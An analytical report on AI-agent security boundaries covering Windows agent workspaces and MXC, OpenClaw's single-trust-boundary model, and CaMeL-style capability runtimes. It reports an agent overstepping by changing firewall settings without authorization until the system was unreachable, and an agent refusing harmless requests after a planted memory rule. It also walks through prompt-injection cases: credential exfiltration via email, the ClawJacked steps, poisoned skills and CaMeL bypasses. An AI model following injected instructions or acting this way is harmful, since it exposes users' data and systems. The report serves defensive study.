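"Users cannot read each other's files" describes how Windows should behave, and the "yes" beside it in Microsoft's table means that the company intends to repair Windows when it behaves otherwise. Microsoft promises updates only "where commercially reasonable" and for supported, up-to-date versions. It also reserves the right to leave a covered flaw unrepaired or to repair one that isn't covered. A promise to repair a boundary doesn't show that the boundary has no holes today, but customers can check the promise against how Microsoft handles a particular vulnerability report. They can't do that with a tick in a coverage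 table.

Microsoft also won't promise more for a control than it promises for the control's trusted computing base, the parts on which its protection relies. Shielded Virtual Machines, for example, help protect a virtual machine's secrets from a malicious administrator of the host, but only if the administrator can't compromise the kernel. Microsoft doesn't treat the separation between administrator and kernel as a boundary, so it doesn't commit to servicing Shielded Virtual Machines.

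### Agent accounts and the agent workspace

In October 2025, Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* announced a preview of Copilot Actions for local files. The agent uses applications on the user's computer by clicking, typing and scrolling. It runs under its own standard Windows account rather than the user's, in an "agent workspace" with its own desktop. The feature is off by default.

Microsoft wrote that the workspace relies on "recognized security boundaries that Microsoft will defend" under its servicing criteria. It didn't name them, but *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the support page for the preview, explains that the workspace runs in a separate Windows session. The separate account and session correspond to the user and session boundaries in those criteria. If the agent exploited a flaw in Windows to read files the user had never shared, whoever reported the flaw could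 cite a specific commitment.

Agents can get read and write access to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first preview builds, users could withhold these folders only by turning the feature off. Later builds ask for consent and let the user choose "allow always", "ask every time" or "never allow" for each agent, apparently for all six folders together. An agent can also open any folder that every signed-in user can open, and by default it can use any application installed for all users. Neither of Microsoft's two documents describes a limit on the agent's network access.

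Microsoft warns in both documents that cross-prompt injection, its term for indirect prompt injection, could lead to data theft or the installation of malware.

Suppose a user has allowed the agent access to the six folders and asks it to sort the Downloads folder. One of the invoices there contains hidden instructions to find last year's tax return in Documents and upload it to a website. The agent can do this without a flaw in Windows, because it is allowed to read both folders and use the browser. It uploads the tax return without crossing a user or session boundary, so the answer to the first question in the Windows criteria would probably be no. Microsoft might change Copilot to resist this attack, but neither document contains a promise to service a successful cross-prompt injection.

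The support page also sets out aims that go further than the controls it describes. They are reasonable goals for a preview, but not guarantees. One aim is that users approve all actions and requests for their data, yet "allow always" removes repeat requests for folder access, and the October announcement says only that Copilot Actions *may* ask for approval of sensitive steps. Another is that administrators have no special access to another user's agent. It is hard to see how Windows could enforce this while Microsoft counts administrators as part of the trusted computing base.

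### The isolation options announced in 2026

At its Build conference in June 2026, Microsoft introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit for confining agents and the code they generate. According to Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), the developer writes a policy stating what to constrain, and Windows enforces it through the chosen kind of isolation. IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* (2026) reports that MXC became generally available on October 7, with the micro-VM option still experimental. The table also includes Windows 365 for Agents, a cloud service that Microsoft plans to connect to MXC.

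| Option | What the system enforces | What the grants still permit |
|---|---|---|
| Process container | Limits on the files and network destinations that a process can reach | Any use of the files and destinations in the policy |
| Session container | A separate account and session, which keep the agent away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices | Any use of the files that the policy opens to the agent's account |
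| WSL container (Linux tools on Windows) | The policy's limits on a Linux environment | Damage to shared project files; use of permitted connections |
| Micro-VM | Hardware-backed separation by a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines | Misuse of any data or connection supplied to the virtual machine |
| Windows 365 for Agents | Separation from the user's own computer, because the agent runs on a cloud PC | Misuse of any account or company data that the agent can reach from the cloud PC |

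In the June announcement, Microsoft does not commit to servicing a bypass of any of these five options. MXC was then in preview, and Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reported in June that the project's code repository carried a warning to developers not to treat any MXC profile as a security boundary. In a later copy of the repository, Microsoft kept that warning and acknowledged that some generated policies were "overly permissive". On Windows, MXC couldn't yet deny access to listed paths or filter connections by host. The June announcement gave a more favourable impression, describing process isolation as restricting access to files and network domains outside the policy.

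The warning predates general availability, so it may not apply to the released version. The criteria don't list MXC, so by Microsoft's default rule it isn't a boundary in its own right.

Some parts of MXC rest on security boundaries that Microsoft lists. IlSoftware.it reports that the process container on Windows uses mechanisms based on AppContainer, and that the session container uses a distinct account and session. A vulnerability in AppContainer would presumably qualify for an update whether or not an agent was inside. But Microsoft defines the AppContainer boundary relative to the capabilities given to the sandbox. If MXC translated a policy for one project folder into capabilities that gave access to the whole disk, AppContainer would be working as designed and no listed boundary would have failed. Restricting an agent to reading only the project folder therefore depends on both AppContainer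 and MXC's translation of the policy, and Microsoft has made no explicit commitment about the translation.

The claim also depends on how people configure the container. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*, a French account of the release, describes three modes. Enforcement mode blocks operations outside the policy. Learning mode blocks them too and records each attempt. Permissive mode records them but lets them through, so a developer can see what an agent needs before tightening the rules. If the developer then leaves the container in permissive mode, the policy blocks nothing, although Windows' other protections still apply.

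Central control over these settings is incomplete. *WSL containers are generally available on Windows* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that administrators can use Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, to disable WSL containers or restrict the sources of their images. Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) reports that Intune policies for MXC will come later. It adds that Windows can enforce a rule about which folders an agent opens, but the company must choose the rule.

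A well-chosen rule can still let harm through. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives an example from the sandbox around its coding agent. By default, the agent can write to most of the project folder and has no network access. It could insert malicious code into the project's installed copy of Prettier, a program that tidies source code. If the user's editor runs Prettier whenever a file is saved, the malicious code then runs outside the sandbox. Because the sandbox, a deterministic control, allows every write involved, OpenAI relies on the model's training, a probabilistic control, to make this less likely.

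### Who draws the line

Microsoft's scheme gives researchers a fair idea of which reports will lead to an update, and it helps customers decide what to use. For example, a company that hosts mutually hostile tenants can find out that it should avoid Windows Server Containers before a tenant breaks out of one. The makers of the agent OpenClaw likewise publish a list of findings that they don't treat as vulnerabilities.

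The objection is that Microsoft is responsible for repairs and also decides what counts as broken. It can leave a serious bypass without an update by classifying the control as defence in depth or by not naming the separation. Microsoft has both narrowed and widened its commitments. In January 2019, four months after first publication, it listed the separation between administrator and kernel as a non-boundary. In October 2024, it added boundaries around the Secure Kernel and around protected areas of memory that rely on virtualization.

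Microsoft excludes the separation between administrators and the kernel because administrators already control a device's security. They can disable protections and uninstall updates, so a barrier there would achieve little. Microsoft excludes defence-in-depth features because bypassing one poses no direct risk by itself. The attacker must also have found a flaw in a boundary or used another technique, such as social engineering, to get started.

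The argument about administrators is persuasive as long as the administrator is the person in charge of the machine. It is weaker if an attacker has taken over the administrator account, although the attacker can then switch off most of the protections anyway.

The argument about defence in depth seems weaker for agents. It assumes that initial access is hard to gain, but an attacker who once had to persuade a person to run a program may now only have to leave text where an agent will read it. Bypasses that used to need a second, harder step could therefore become easier to use. Separate agent accounts partly address this, because an attacker who takes over the agent starts with a standard account and must still cross the user boundary. If the agent runs under the user's own account without a container, the attacker gets all of the user's access at once.

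## OpenClaw: one trust boundary per installation

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that by default runs commands directly on its user's computer rather than in a container. It can also read and write files, browse the web and send messages, and people talk to it through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The developer Peter Steinberger launched it in November 2025, and it became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. According to Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), a Russian-language history of its security problems, he built it within weeks by "vibe coding" (letting a language model write the code), with little testing or thought for security.

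All of OpenClaw's work passes through the gateway, a server program that normally runs on the user's machine. The gateway connects the messaging apps, keeps the sessions (conversations and their stored transcripts) and applies the rules about tools. An operator is someone who can log in to the gateway and control it. Operators can also pair other devices with it, and the gateway can then run commands on those devices too.

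### The central rule

OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, according to the September 2026 version of its *Security trust model*. Each gateway is meant for a single operator or "a mutually trusting team". People who might attack one another need separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the agent's authority. Suppose a team of four connects an agent to Slack and gives it a login for the accounting system. The intern has no login of her own, but she can ask the agent to look something up using its login. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), an earlier version of the documentation, warns that any permitted sender in this kind of Slack deployment can trigger tool calls within the agent's policy and could use them to extract credentials or files.

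OpenClaw mainly protects against outsiders. Roughly, people the operator hasn't admitted can't give the agent orders through its messaging channels or control panel. The gateway enforces this with its login, pairing codes for unknown senders and lists of permitted groups. The maintainers assume that the host machine is sound and that anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration is a trusted operator. They exclude from the security model whatever people inside the boundary do to each other.

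OpenClaw's developers recommend that operators first decide who can talk to the agent, then decide where it can act, and consider the model last, assuming that an attacker can manipulate it. In their experience, most failures happen when someone messages the agent and it does what they ask, with no clever exploit involved.

### The trust boundary matrix

The maintainers sort vulnerability reports using a nine-row table, the trust boundary matrix, which lists each control's meaning and a common misreading of it. Several rows cover powers that look alarming to a researcher but that the operator is supposed to have, such as running commands on a paired device. Three other rows matter more to people deciding whether to share a gateway.

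The session key tells the gateway which conversation a request belongs to. The first misreading is that it also works as a boundary between users. If one operator uses a colleague's session key to read her chat history, a web developer would recognise a familiar flaw, in which changing an identifier in a request opens someone else's record. The OpenClaw maintainers close reports of this because any operator with read access is allowed to see the gateway's sessions. A company that puts all its customers on one gateway and gives each a session key separates their conversations but doesn't protect the customers from one another.

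In the row on prompt and content guardrails, the maintainers claim only that these reduce the risk of someone abusing the model. They list as a misreading the belief that a successful prompt injection proves the attacker bypassed authentication. An injected instruction can make an agent misuse its existing permissions without giving the attacker a login or the agent any new permission. The guardrails are probabilistic, and the maintainers do not promise a failure rate for them.

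The third row covers session visibility. By default, an unsandboxed agent with tools can list, read and search every agent's sessions on the gateway, including other users' transcripts, and can send messages to those sessions. A sandboxed agent can reach only its own session and those descended from it, but unsandboxed agents can still read its transcripts. Operators can narrow this access in the settings, but the maintainers don't accept the default itself as a vulnerability.

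OpenClaw's maintainers treated a related problem somewhat differently in February. OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* (2026), an advisory from the project, reported that the session tools reached further "than some operators intended" and rated the problem medium, at 6.9 out of 10. It described this mainly as a configuration problem for installations whose users don't trust each other equally. The advisory doesn't quite contradict the September text, because operators can know about and accept wide access. But by September it would have been wrong to read the advisory as a promise to keep users' sessions apart by default.

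### Approvals and the default settings

OpenClaw can ask the operator to approve a command before running it. The maintainers call these approvals "guardrails for operator intent" because they help operators notice commands they didn't mean to allow but don't isolate hostile users from each other.

An approval applies to one exact request, and the gateway also tries to tie it to any local file that the command names directly. The gateway doesn't track every way a program can load more code. For example, an approved Python script may import a library that someone has altered, and the approval won't necessarily cover that change. The maintainers recommend sandboxes and separate hosts where users need a strong boundary.

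Approvals can also help when no attacker is involved. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis by researchers at Ant Group and Tsinghua University, describes an agent that was given a basic diagnostic request and went on to change firewall settings and restart services without authorization, until nobody could reach the system. Each step seemed justifiable on its own. A prompt before the first firewall change might have stopped the sequence, if the operator had read it.

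By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host without asking. The maintainers say they chose this intentionally for a single trusted operator. The operator is already entitled to run commands on the machine, and an assistant that works in the background would be much less useful if it kept stopping for permission. The argument is weaker for a team, because one member's request can affect everyone's files and accounts. It is also weaker when the command comes from a web page rather than an operator.

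Sandboxing is also off by default, as OpenClaw's vulnerability policy acknowledges. OpenClaw's current overview, *Security*, still calls the defaults "conservative", which is fair as a description of who can reach the agent. On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, most messaging channels send strangers a pairing code, and the operator must permit each group. The defaults are much less conservative about what the agent can do once a message gets through. It can run commands without approval and, if it has the messaging tool, send messages across conversations and between messaging services.

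### Findings the maintainers close

The September text lists ten kinds of report that the maintainers close without action. The most important kind describes prompt injection alone, with no bypass of a policy, authentication or the sandbox. They also close reports that assume hostile users on one gateway, and minor findings about gateways that only the local machine can reach.

The exclusion for prompt injection resembles Microsoft's servicing rule for Windows. It saves volunteers from handling every transcript in which someone persuades the model to do something foolish, but it also means that the label "not a vulnerability" is a poor guide to how much damage an attack can do.

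A test by the security company Varonis shows how damaging an attack in the excluded class can be. Oracore's *OpenClaw fixes let you block agent phishing* reports that Varonis built an OpenClaw agent named Pinchy and gave it a Gmail inbox containing synthetic business data and mock secrets. One email claimed to be from a team lead called Dan, who needed access to a staging system during a production incident. The agent found mock cloud keys, database connection strings and SSH credentials, and forwarded them to an outside recipient in plain text. By this account, the agent bypassed no controls because it could already read the inbox and send email, so the maintainers' rule would classify the theft as prompt injection alone.

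An injection does count if it helps an attacker bypass another control. In April 2026, the project fixed a flaw in the commands that change the gateway's configuration. Snyk, a security company, explains that an attacker could use a prompt-injected model to change settings reserved for the operator. The gateway was supposed to block the model from making such changes, so this was a policy bypass as well as an injection. CraftedSignal lists what appears to be the same flaw as CVE-2026-45006.

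The wording of the exclusion can therefore affect what researchers report. One undated version of OpenClaw's policy lists "Prompt injection attacks" as out of scope without qualification, and a researcher reading it might not have reported the configuration flaw at all. Researchers reading the qualified version can see what they still need to demonstrate.

OpenClaw's policy treats the agent's memory file, MEMORY.md, as a trusted local file, and reports that require write access to such files are out of scope. An outsider may not need that access, because the agent writes to the file itself and untrusted text can determine what it writes. In one case study by Deng and colleagues, an attacker got a fabricated rule into an OpenClaw agent's memory, and the agent went on refusing harmless requests in later sessions. If the attacker did this purely through text that the agent read, a report of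 the attack would probably fall under the policy's exclusion for prompt injection.

### From one user to a trusting team

In February, the maintainers described OpenClaw's security model as one for a "single-user/personal assistant". They recommended a separate machine or virtual server for each user. The September text lists both a single operator and a mutually trusting team as supported arrangements.

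The change is partly one of emphasis. The February text already said a company team could share an agent if everyone was inside the same trust boundary and the agent handled only business. It advised using a dedicated machine or container and keeping personal accounts off it. OpenClaw's built-in audit command also warned operators whose configuration suggested several users, so the maintainers evidently expected some operators to depart from the personal model.

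OpenClaw has changed more than its rule of one trust boundary per installation. In the release post for version 2.0, at the end of August, its team said they had wanted to hand tasks to each other while building the release with their own agents. They added shared sessions because they couldn't bring in a colleague without losing what the agent already knew.

OpenClaw now shows who started a session, who owns it and who is present. OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* warns that these are usability features and that anyone who can operate an agent can make it do anything it is able to do. Operators can also assign roles that limit which agents a person may use and whether that person can see other people's sessions. According to OpenClaw's *Identity and roles*, these limits are off by default, and even when configured, they organize work among people who already trust each other. For customers or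 other tenants who need protection from one another, OpenClaw offers an experimental tool that gives each tenant a separate gateway in its own container.

These warnings are unusually frank for features that resemble access control, but they don't define what it means for a team to be mutually trusting. Even if four colleagues trust each other completely, one of them may ask an agent to summarise a hostile web page. With the default session visibility, instructions in the page could make the agent search all four people's transcripts for passwords. Each colleague's security therefore depends on what the others' agents read, even when everyone acts in good faith.

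The shared features have also had ordinary bugs. The security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw in 2026 and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, rating two high, sixteen medium and six low, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own post. One recurring problem was that permissions got lost between the steps of an agent's request. One lesson was that revoking access should take effect immediately, even for tasks already in progress. The project repaired every actionable finding, so the maintainers evidently fix faulty permissions even though they call them guardrails.

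### Exposed gateways and a repaired flaw

The vulnerability policy puts exposure to the public internet out of scope, but many people have exposed their gateways. Clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) takes the 245,000 figure from research by the security company Cyera, which disclosed the four flaws in April. The figure counts servers that anyone on the internet could reach. It doesn't show how many an attacker could enter or how many had been attacked.

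Xakep reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, of the security company Dvuln, examined several dozen exposed OpenClaw installations by hand and found eight with no protection. Through an unprotected control panel, a stranger could read conversations, copy keys and run commands. One panel displayed the code for linking a new device to the owner's Signal account.

This happened because the gateway automatically trusted connections from its own machine. Some operators had put it behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives traffic from the internet and passes it on. With the wrong settings, every request from the internet appeared to come from the local machine. According to OpenClaw's February text, the gateway checks for this and treats proxied connections as local only if the operator has listed the proxy as trusted.

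The same assumption led to a flaw that affected people who had followed the instructions. Oasis Security found it in February and named it ClawJacked. The attack begins when a developer with a password-protected gateway that accepts only local connections visits a malicious website (The Hacker News, *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket*, 2026).

1. A script on the page opens a connection to the gateway. Browsers allow this kind of connection from a web page to the user's own machine.
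2. The script guesses passwords as fast as it can, because the gateway doesn't limit attempts from the local machine.
3. Once it has the password, it registers as a trusted device. The gateway approves local devices without asking the user.
4. The attacker can now control the agent and read its configuration and logs.

OpenClaw's maintainers released a fix within 24 hours of the report. They had good reason to treat this differently from the local-only findings they close, because the attacker started outside the trust boundary and gained administrator access. The authentication that the whole security model depends on failed, and the attack required neither prompt injection nor a careless configuration.

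### Third-party skills

Skills are add-ons that combine written instructions, commands and outside software, and people share them through a public catalogue called ClawHub. Xakep reports that researchers have found hundreds of malicious skills. Deng and colleagues cite an audit by Liu and colleagues that found vulnerabilities in about 26% of community-contributed agent skills, though this figure includes honest mistakes. In a case study by Deng and colleagues, a poisoned skill silently took over from a legitimate one, so an ordinary user request returned the attacker's output.

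The maintainers treat installing code as a decision to trust it. The February text tells operators to regard skill folders as trusted code, and OpenClaw's policy treats plugins, which extend the program itself, the same way. Reading files or running commands is expected behaviour for a plugin the operator has installed, so a vulnerability report has to show something more, such as a plugin that loads without authentication.

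This is consistent, since the gateway can't easily tell a thief's file access from a backup tool's. But it makes the boundary's security depend on how well people can judge a stranger's code. In February, the project arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to examine every skill published to ClawHub. According to Penligent, a security vendor, the project cautioned in its announcement that scanning was not a complete solution. A scan can miss a harmful instruction written in ordinary English, and it doesn't protect someone who installs a skill from elsewhere.

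### Whom *Taming OpenClaw* trusts

*Taming OpenClaw* (March 2026) divides the agent's work into five stages, from loading plugins to executing actions, and examines attacks at each. Its threat model differs from the OpenClaw project's mainly in which parties count as trusted.

| Party or component | OpenClaw's documents | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Host operating system | Trusted | Trusted |
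| The model | Open to manipulation | Trusted weights, but open to manipulation through its inputs |
| Installed plugins and skills | Trusted once the operator installs them | Possible adversaries |
| Another user of the same gateway | Trusted; otherwise needs a separate gateway | Possible adversary, the "malicious tenant" |
| Web pages and files | Untrusted, but a successful injection alone is not a vulnerability | Possible adversaries |

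The malicious tenant is an authorized user who tries to escape an isolated area and read other tenants' data. OpenClaw's maintainers don't claim to isolate tenants within one gateway, so this attack wouldn't break any promise they make. It is still a real danger for a company that has put strangers on one gateway. None of the paper's five case studies involves such a tenant, so they provide no evidence about how easily the attack would work.

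Deng and colleagues also place the agent's core program, which manages memory and plans tasks, in the trusted computing base. They assume that the adversary can't compromise it, yet their own attacks corrupt both the memory and the plan. As with the model weights that Dehghantanha trusts, the assumption can only mean that nobody has tampered with the program, and it doesn't guarantee what the agent will do.

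The paper proposes five layers of defensive controls and includes a table that matches them to fifteen threats. The paper claims redundant protection with no single point of failure, but the table assigns only one layer to ten of the threats. One of these is prompt injection, for which the only listed defence is input filtering. A later layer might still block the resulting data theft, which has its own row. The table shows the design's intended coverage, and the paper reports no test of the combined defences.

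### Whether the model fits its users

The United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* describes a service that follows the rule closely by giving each person an isolated OpenClaw workspace in a hardened container. It suggests uses such as a hackathon with 200 participants or a class of students. OpenClaw's model suits these cases well because the organizers don't have to rely on session keys or roles to keep participants apart.

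The single-boundary model fits less well where the maintainers might expect it to fit best, with one person and one assistant. In OpenClaw's release post, the example of a simple starting task is an agent that watches the user's inbox for emails from their children's school and reports anything important on Telegram. This agent has only one operator, but anyone who knows the email address can put text in front of it. Pairing codes don't screen these senders because email reaches the agent as data rather than as a chat message. If everyone who can message an agent shares its authority, these senders might share it too.

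The maintainers anticipate manipulation and try to limit the damage it can cause, but the default settings leave most of that work to the operator. For the school emails, the hardened configuration in the February text would be a good start because it denies the agent shell commands and file access, neither of which it needs to report a homework deadline. The agent would still need to read the inbox and send messages, so a hostile email could contain instructions to pass on the contents of other emails.

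## CaMeL and capability-based runtimes: proved properties and their conditions

An agent that watches an inbox has to read text from strangers, and in OpenClaw the model that reads it also chooses the next tool call. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a Google DeepMind design that gives these two jobs to different models. Ordinary software controls how far the strangers' text can influence what the agent does.

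*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes CaMeL's security as argued rather than proved. Proofs published in 2026 cover other systems that resemble CaMeL, and each depends on conditions that a deployed agent may not meet.

### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL has three parts, which Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe before adding a fourth of their own.

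- The planner is a language model that sees the user's request but no untrusted data. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, which fixes the tools the agent may call and the order of the calls.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted data and has no tools. The program calls it like a function, for example to extract a name from an email.
- The interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny".

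CaMeL calls the tags capabilities. Elsewhere in computer security, a capability is usually a permission to act on some resource, as it is in Agent libOS below.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send the quarterly report to Bob, whose address is in the meeting notes. The planner might write this program, adapted from a sample by Nikolaou and colleagues:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting-notes.txt")
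address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes, EmailAddress)
report  = read_file("quarterly-report.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

An attacker who can edit the notes could add an instruction to forward the whole inbox to mallory@example.net. The attack fails at the second line. The quarantined model may try to follow the instruction, but it has no tools, and the program contains no step that forwards an inbox.

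The attacker would do better to write "Bob's new address is mallory@example.net". The quarantined model returns this address as Bob's, and it passes the type check too because it is well formed. The interpreter tags it as coming from the notes. If the policy requires the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, the interpreter stops the attack at the fourth line, before the email goes out.

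Bob's real address comes from the same notes and carries the same tag, so this policy also blocks the legitimate request. A policy could instead use the other tag and allow the email if the recipient is already entitled to read the report. This would block the email to Mallory and allow the one to Bob, as long as somebody had recorded Bob as a reader. Otherwise the user has to approve the address or type it into the request.

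### The guarantee and its exclusions

The table gives CaMeL's guarantee for this request.

| Part | CaMeL with a trusted-recipient policy |
|---|---|
| Property | Text in the notes cannot add a tool call to the program, and the interpreter sends no file to an address taken from the notes |
| Adversary | Anyone who can write the notes, knows the design and can make the quarantined model return any answer |
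| Enforcing point | The interpreter, before each tool call |
| Assumptions | The user's request and the system prompt are honest; the tools that the operator marks as trusted return honest data; the interpreter tags values correctly; every tool call passes through it |
| Exclusions | False text in an answer; information that leaks through the program's choices, timing or refusals; harm that the policy permits; calls that the user wrongly approves |

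The guarantee does not cover false text, which is the easiest exclusion to overlook. If the user asks for a summary of the meeting notes, the attacker can make the quarantined model report that the meeting approved a payment nobody discussed. The program can show the user this summary without breaking any policy, and the user may then make the payment.

A user can also give a document authority that the policy would otherwise deny it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL's threat model excludes one such case, in which the user asks the agent to make whatever payment a file specifies and an attacker has replaced the file. The agent does what the user asked. Taking Bob's address from the notes is a milder case, and tracking sources cannot determine whether the user was right to trust the notes.

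CaMeL also doesn't ensure that the operator's policies are good. If a policy lets the agent email anyone in the company, the tags on the report won't stop the agent from sending it to a colleague's compromised mailbox.

Strict policies tend to shift work to the user, because the obvious way to handle a legitimate request that the policy refuses is to ask the user to approve it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a screen, describes an earlier design in which the quarantined model may return only booleans, numbers, dates and choices from a list, and the user must approve any free text. The guarantee for free text therefore depends on the user's attention, which may fade after repeated approvals.

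What the user approves also matters. Dongol models an agent whose user approves the next use of the email tool, whatever the email contains. An injected instruction can use up that approval by sending private data, and the monitor then refuses the reply the user meant to send. If the user approves one exact message, an injected call can send only that message. Even then, an attacker who can time the replies may learn whether some private value equals the approved text, because the message goes out one step earlier if the two match.

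### Tasks completed and attacks blocked

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents use tools to complete tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's own evaluation on AgentDojo found two successful injections. One was the payment case above. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's string matching counted this as a successful attack.

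*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to groups of agents. Summarising the AgentDojo evidence, it describes CaMeL as much more secure than simpler defences such as spotlighting, which marks untrusted text for the model, and the reduction in completed tasks as comparatively modest.

Garby and colleagues found a much higher cost when they reran CaMeL on 16 AgentDojo banking tasks with nine attacks. They repeated each run three times and tested CaMeL with its policy checks on and off.

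| Policy checks | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 1 of 240 |
| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |

The attack counts differ because some runs didn't finish. With only 16 distinct tasks, the completion rates are imprecise (the 95% interval for the 37.5% figures is plus or minus 26.6 points). But the loss also occurs outside banking. On AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack, CaMeL with its policies completed 7 of 21, and a comparable system called TypeGuard dropped from 15 to 8 with its policies on.

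The runs with checks off do not show how an undefended agent would perform, because the planner still wrote the program before the system read any untrusted data. This alone defeats many attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or a file read that a program written only for the user's task wouldn't contain. For example, if the user only asked for a summary of recent transactions, the program contains no transfer call for an injected instruction to exploit.

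Both successful attacks among those 97 pairings occurred with the policy checks off, when the planner was asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool was named in it, so the file's author could choose the tool calls even though the planner had never seen the file.

On these figures, the policies prevented five successful attacks in 622 attacked runs and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. That benefit looks small relative to the loss, but the benchmark contains only existing attacks. The policies are meant for an adversary who studies the program and exploits whatever it leaves open, such as Bob's address. Designers of an agent with access to a bank account should plan for that kind of adversary.

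*ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL also ran significantly slower than lightweight defences based on prompts or filters, because each task may require writing a program, correcting its errors and making extra calls to the quarantined model.

### What researchers have proved

Proving anything about prompt injection requires first defining what counts as a leak. A rule that nothing an attacker receives may depend on the user's private data would be too strict, because an assistant whose job includes sending its owner's availability to anyone who proposes a meeting would break it.

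Dongol therefore compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. Write Act(*r*) for what the attacker supplies in a run *r*, and Obs(*r*) for what the attacker sees. Two runs with different secrets leak when

Act(*r*₁) = Act(*r*₂) and Obs(*r*₁) ≠ Obs(*r*₂).

The attacker did the same thing both times but saw different results, so the results reveal something about the secrets. The agent is "relatively secure" if every pair of secrets that leaks in the real agent also leaks in some pair of runs of the reference agent, starting from the same memory and trusted inputs. An injected "send your calendar" therefore counts as harmless to the meeting assistant, because the attacker could have asked for a meeting, but an injection that adds a password reset code counts as a leak.

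The definition can permit large leaks. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone who guesses a secret whether the guess was right. For any two secrets, some guess would have told them apart, so an injection that reveals the entire secret counts as relatively secure. The definition also covers only leaks, so it does not apply to an injection that deletes the quarterly report and tells the attacker nothing.

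Dongol checked verdicts on 25 small agents with Isabelle/HOL, software that verifies each step of a proof. Several of them resemble CaMeL:

- Without tags, an agent that separates the planner from the quarantined model still leaks. The quarantined model can copy the user's private notes into an answer, and the program sends the answer to the attacker.
- With tags and a check that refuses to send private values, the agent is secure whatever the quarantined model does. But the check refuses every reply in this example, including the honest one. If the attacker can see the refused requests, the agent leaks again.
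- If the program sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer, the agent leaks despite the tags. Both numbers are public constants, so both pass the check, but the choice between them can reveal something about the notes.

The last verdict applies to CaMeL's normal mode, in which tags follow data but not the conditions under which the program uses it. CaMeL's strict mode also tracks those conditions, which is meant to close this leak. Dongol leaves strict mode to future work, but Garby and colleagues found a gap in how CaMeL tracks conditions, so strict mode apparently has that gap too.

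In their example, an email to an outsider must not reveal whether an account balance is above some threshold. CaMeL blocks a program that tests the balance and then sends the email. The following version, a classic from the 1970s, gets through:

1. Set two public variables, *tmp* and *rich*, to true.
2. If the balance is above the threshold, set *tmp* to false.
3. If *tmp* is true, set *rich* to false.
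4. If *rich* is true, send the email.

When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in step 3. The interpreter marks a variable as secret only when it runs an assignment, so *rich* remains public and true, and the email goes out. When the balance is low, *rich* becomes false and no email goes out. The recipient learns whether the balance is high or low, even though the test in step 4 used only a public variable.

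This shows that CaMeL's tracking can't support a guarantee for every program the planner might write. It isn't a ready-made attack on CaMeL, because an attacker who can only edit the meeting notes doesn't write the program. Garby and colleagues also found a simpler fault: inserting an untrusted value into a string makes the result trusted. If the planner had built Bob's address by appending a domain to a username from the notes, the trusted-recipient policy might have accepted it.

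Garby and colleagues propose LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. They prove a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent runs. Roughly, an observer who sees only public outputs can't learn anything about the secrets except what can be inferred from whether the program finishes. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof system, and it applies to the interpreter they actually run.

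Randori, an agent they built in this language, completed 36 of 48 banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL did with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. Part of the gain probably comes from the rules, because Randori implements only a subset of CaMeL's policies and its planner may "endorse" untrusted data, which relabels the data as trusted. Both successful attacks were versions of the payment case, and endorsement let them through. In tests of two models without endorsement, no attack succeeded, but the number of tasks Randori completed fell from 36 to 30 on one and from 31 to 26 on the other.

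The confidentiality theorem still holds after an endorsement, but it no longer protects the payment. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops an over-permissive planner from endorsing freely, though it must do so before it receives any untrusted data.

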